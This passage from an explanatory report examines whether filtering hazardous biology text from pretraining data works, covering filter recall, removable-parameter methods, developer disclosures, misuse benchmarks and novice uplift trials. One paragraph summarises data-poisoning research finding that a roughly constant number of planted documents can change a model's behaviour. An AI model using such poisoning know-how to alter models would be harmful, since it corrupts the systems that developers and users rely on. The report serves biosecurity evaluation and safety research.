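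Whether the number of mentions or their share of the corpus matters more depends on how models learn, and few experiments separate the two. Kandpal and colleagues' trivia results can't, because within one corpus a fact with ten times as many mentions also has ten times the share. Gu and colleagues did, and found that a small model didn't learn facts below a certain share of its training text, however often they appeared. On that evidence, the 45,000 additional documents add little risk if a developer enlarges the corpus but not the model.

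Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in a corpus to change a model's behavior, points the other way. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that the number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models and corpora grew, even though their share of the corpus fell. However, planted documents are designed to have an effect, unlike a stray page about a laboratory method.

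Developers usually enlarge the model along with the corpus, and larger models can learn rarer facts. Even if the share missed stays constant, the new model could learn a fact from surviving mentions that were too sparse for the old one. For rare knowledge, the number missed is therefore a better warning sign than the share, which is reassuring only while the model stays small.

Rathi and Radford's largest model trained on roughly 30 times as much text as their smallest, so with the same classifier it also trained on about 30 times as many tokens that the filter missed. Filtering still had a larger effect on the largest model. But its unfiltered counterpart had also trained on about 30 times as much medical text as the smallest unfiltered model, so the wider gap between filtered and unfiltered models at the larger size doesn't show that the missed tokens were harmless.

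Roland and colleagues measured more directly how much a model learns from missed text. They trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus about 1 percent specialist text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They hid the labels on half of the training data, so that a filter could find only half of the specialist text. Removing that half prevented very little learning. A model trained on the filtered data did as well on the specialist subjects as the unfiltered model had done after 85 percent of its training.

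A filter with high overall recall can also miss every mention of a particular fact. Suppose the filter in the example catches every scientific paper and misses every forum post, and 5 percent of the documents on the subject are forum posts. Its recall is 95 percent, but a fact discussed only in forums keeps all 40 of its mentions in the smaller corpus and all 400 in the larger one. If the corpus grows by adding forums, recall will fall as well.

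### Knowledge in removable parameters

Since no filter catches everything, some researchers have tried to make its mistakes matter less. They leave the target text in the corpus, steer what the model learns from it into a small set of parameters, and delete those parameters after training. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of each layer of the model for this purpose and treat the training text in three ways:

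- Text labeled as target material changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text labeled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off.
- Unlabeled text, which may include missed target material, can change everything.

The method depends on an effect called absorption. Once the reserved parameters have specialized in the target subject, training on unlabeled text about that subject also changes mainly those parameters. Deleting them then removes much of what the model learned from that text.

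Shilov and colleagues first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled, a fifth of the Spanish text. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. With a filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The leaked share was smaller in larger models, but the models ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

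They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The missed material occurred more naturally in this experiment, because articles on other topics often contain some biology. At the same level of general knowledge, their model was worse at biology than models trained with either of two filters, one of which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their model needed about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general ability.

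Roland and colleagues give each subject its own removable module. With complete labels, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its subject. With half the labels hidden, the model with those modules switched off did as well on the removed subjects as the unfiltered model had done after 60 percent of its training. The filtered model did as well as the unfiltered model had done after 85 percent. Switching off modules therefore kept out clearly more knowledge than filtering, but a lot still got through.

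The modules also let a developer offer several versions of one model, for instance with virology switched on only for approved researchers. Producing five such versions by filtering would take five training runs. Roland and colleagues list open questions, including whether later training to follow instructions would weaken the separation, and whether the method works for abilities that overlap heavily with useful ones.

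Absorption may be weakest for the rare material that filters are most likely to miss. Roland and colleagues attribute absorption to the similarity between unlabeled text and the text a module has already specialized in. Spanish is easy to recognize, and an unlabeled Spanish story closely resembles the labeled ones. A document that a classifier misses because it looks like nothing in the training examples might not be similar enough, and would then change the ordinary parameters. The tests with hidden labels don't settle this, because the missed text was otherwise much like the labeled text. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their target subject, at about 4 percent of the Wikipedia text, was probably more common than truly hazardous material would be.

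### What developers have disclosed

Most leading developers use at least basic safety filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but the companies publish little about it. In the model card for its open model gpt-oss, quoted in Fortune (2025), OpenAI mentions using filters first built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". A researcher told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" and attributed the secrecy to competition and copyright worries. Casper and colleagues note that model cards also often omit how much computation the filtering took.

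Anthropic has been more open about its doubts about filtering. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, wrote in 2026 that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' results. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei expected that an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models became able to do their own research. The company preferred classifiers that screen requests and answers. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the filters were or how large the models were.

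Anthropic has also called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, and has described removable parameters as an alternative.

Developers of specialized biology models have been more specific about what they leave out. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify making a model's parameters public.

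None of these disclosures includes the filter's measured recall on the training corpus. Without it, we can't tell from the fact that a developer filtered its data whether a larger corpus exposed the model to more hazardous text or less.

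## What misuse evaluations show about rare knowledge

Because developers don't publish the recall of their filters, outsiders mostly judge a filter by testing the finished model. For biology, the usual test is the one that O'Brien and colleagues used, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, written by academics and technical consultants. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,520 questions in six categories:

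- dual-use virology
- bioweapons and bioterrorism
- reverse genetics and easy editing
- enhanced potential pandemic pathogens
- viral vector research
- expanding access

### A proxy and its flaws

A public test of truly dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and the team withheld 122 biology questions.

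The researchers used the withheld questions to check whether the public ones were a good proxy. They tested two models before and after a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and each time the scores on the two sets were close. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for the withheld ones. But the same people wrote both sets with the same threats in mind, so the check can't cover knowledge that none of them thought of.

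WMDP-Bio also leans toward knowledge that is easy to find. Its questions draw on published research and public history, and according to the WMDP paper, a low-skilled person could find much of the material on the practical stages through routine online searches. A model could do well on such questions without having learned anything rare.

Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps.

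High scores can also partly reflect shortcuts that require no knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They had trained their own models only until the models reached about 50 percent on the public questions, which is only slightly better than always choosing the longest answer.

Deep Ignorance therefore used the two stricter formats described earlier for its results, with 868 questions when the answer options are shown and 1,076 when they are hidden.

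### Practical laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to test practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. Its questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, of which 172 require images.

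*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the correct ones. With ten statements, a random answer is right about once in a thousand tries.

Experts scored 22.2 percent when given 15 to 30 minutes per question and allowed to use anything except language models and colleagues. The best model in the original 2025 study outperformed 94 percent of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialties. The newer Beam model was tested only on the questions without images, on which experts score 21.1 percent. Its developers place it among the highest-performing models.

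Novices with ordinary web search scored 5.1 percent, so the answers must be hard to find online or hard for a novice to recognize. The models' high scores are therefore evidence that they can supply practical knowledge that is hard to get from a web search.

Misuse evaluation scores don't show whether a model learned an answer from one obscure page, which a filter could remove, or worked it out from general principles and thousands of ordinary papers.

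### Questions nobody wrote

A fixed test can be used to estimate how much of a large body of knowledge a model has if the questions are a random sample. Suppose a field contains 10,000 facts, and a model fails on all 500 that an evaluator picks at random. If the model knew 60 of the 10,000, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that the sample included none of those 60, so the evaluator could be fairly confident that the model knows fewer than 60.

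Nobody has a list of all the hazardous facts in biology, so experts choose the questions, and the calculation no longer applies. The model could fail all 500 questions and still be able to output hundreds of facts that the experts never considered. We would learn just as little about those facts from a score of 90 percent. The model would probably do worse on them than on the test questions, since experts tend to think of the facts that people write about most, but the test can't show how much worse.

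Li and colleagues tried to cover the field by working through the stages of developing a weapon and writing questions for most of them. This approach makes the test less likely to overlook a whole stage, but it doesn't measure how many facts within each stage the questions miss. They also left some areas out on purpose because the test is public. They make a similar criticism of developers' private evaluations, which test only a few specific routes to harm. A model that does badly on those routes may do better on others.

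Extrapolating from a model's own answers, as KnowSum does, wouldn't fill this gap either, because developers train models to refuse questions on these subjects.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

A model may also give a harmful answer so rarely that no test catches it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that a test with n samples works well for behavior more common than 1 in n. For much rarer behavior, the test almost always records zero cases, whether the true probability is one in ten billion or far lower.

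In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces a given behavior. This gives more information per query than recording only whether the behavior occurs. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they forecast the highest probability in a larger set of queries.

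They take the ten highest elicitation probabilities, p, in the test and convert each to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

For many kinds of distribution, the highest scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line and extend it. In terms of p, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same factor, as in this invented example:

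| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Each step halves the number of zeros. A developer could forecast the other two rows from the first two alone, and would learn that a behavior absent from a small test is likely to appear in heavy use.

The researchers tested this on requests for harmful chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent over a wider range of settings. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than forecasting too high.

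Going from 900 queries to 90,000 means an extrapolation factor of 99, far beyond the range in which Orlitsky and colleagues could guarantee a forecast of unseen species. Jones and colleagues can go further because they assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, much as Heaps' law does for vocabulary growth. They tested their method only up to a thousandfold increase. They also assumed that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so a new kind of user could make the forecast wrong, as the mountain soups could in the earlier example.

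The method also requires someone to name the behavior in advance. It forecasts how often a model will state a particular thing, not how many hazardous things it knows. Detecting rare behavior remains difficult even when researchers know what to look for. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for generating examples of rare behavior and found that none of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline that starts by collecting real examples through repeated sampling.

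### Novices at a desk

None of these tests involve a person trying to use the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues gave people without biology training difficult computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only web search, and others could also use several leading models from 2025. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks. The second task is similar to the Virology Capabilities Test but covers human pathogens.

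| Task | Web search only | Web search and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

With the models' help, novices did better than experts on the first two tasks. Overall, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

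The sample was also small. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks, alternating between the two conditions, and another 47 did the coding and long-form tasks. Participants knew which condition they were in, and this may have affected how hard they tried.

In the last row of the table, the most interesting for rare knowledge, both groups received the key scientific paper and the models gave no measurable advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper changed the task from finding information to reading it. If so, much of the models' value in the other tasks may have come from finding the right information. But this was a single task, the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions, and some models refused to help with it.

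Novices using models often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3 percent, while the models alone scored 49.2 percent. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so on written tests a lack of judgment is a smaller handicap for someone willing to copy the model's answer.

Developers run similar trials before releasing models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable gains on tasks about acquiring biological weapons in its trials with Claude Opus 4, though earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards and described them as a precaution prompted by rising evaluation scores.

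### Novices at a laboratory bench

The largest public trial of hands-on work found much less benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to have language models and the internet, and the rest to have the internet alone. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the developers' safety classifiers were off.

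The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

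The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, the trial couldn't have reliably detected a moderate benefit. If models had doubled the odds of success, it would have had only a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent.

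The partial results slightly favored the people with models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

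Hong and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gap between the models' benchmark scores and these results. Benchmark questions come from experts who use the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, forty percent of those given models never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

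The models in this trial often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. The researchers point out that newer biology systems make fewer such errors, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Text, skill, materials and judgment

These trials bear on a long-running disagreement about what stops people from misusing biology. Rare text in a training corpus could matter a great deal if the main obstacle is finding information, but it matters much less if the obstacle is manual skill, access to materials or the judgment to notice and fix mistakes.

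The desk study supports the first view. Novices with only web search scored far below experts, but novices using models outscored experts on two of the tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people can now reach "enough rare knowledge" to attempt misuse.

The laboratory trial supports the second view, since almost everyone failed the central tasks with or without a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, which suggests that poor judgment was an obstacle.

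Skill mattered more for some tasks than for others. More than half of the people without models learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult without a teacher. The trial provided the laboratory and supplies, so its results don't reflect how hard these are to obtain.

The trial also didn't test rare text. Growing cells and assembling DNA are standard techniques, and anyone can find guides to them online. The results show that plentiful information often isn't enough for a novice, but not how much a rare piece of information would help someone who already has the skill, materials and judgment.

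### When the user is a scientist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Three cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins. Anthropic does not allege that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines.

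In one case, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for virus research, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. In another, a researcher spent several weeks using older, weaker models to plan studies, analyze data and interpret results. Anthropic judged the models' help to be mostly clerical. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's safeguards let most of the work through because the company had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, and the researchers were studying new compounds.

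A trial with novices can't measure how much a model would help a trained researcher, who can ask precise questions, spot a wrong answer and test a promising one. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference in skill may explain why AI systems sped up the work of trained scientists in other studies but did little for the novices in their own trial. A rare fact is also more useful to someone who can act on it. But a scientist is better able than a novice to find the original paper without a model.

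The cases don't show that the help depended on rare text. Most of the help Anthropic describes was planning, analysis and writing, which draw on broad knowledge of the literature. Filtering out a few obscure documents would probably have changed little of that help.

Anthropic chose these cases as notable examples, so they don't show how common such use is, and it does not present them as evidence of an imminent threat. It also withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

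Misuse evaluations show a gap in what developers have tested. Anthropic reports that its 2025 models clearly tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models.
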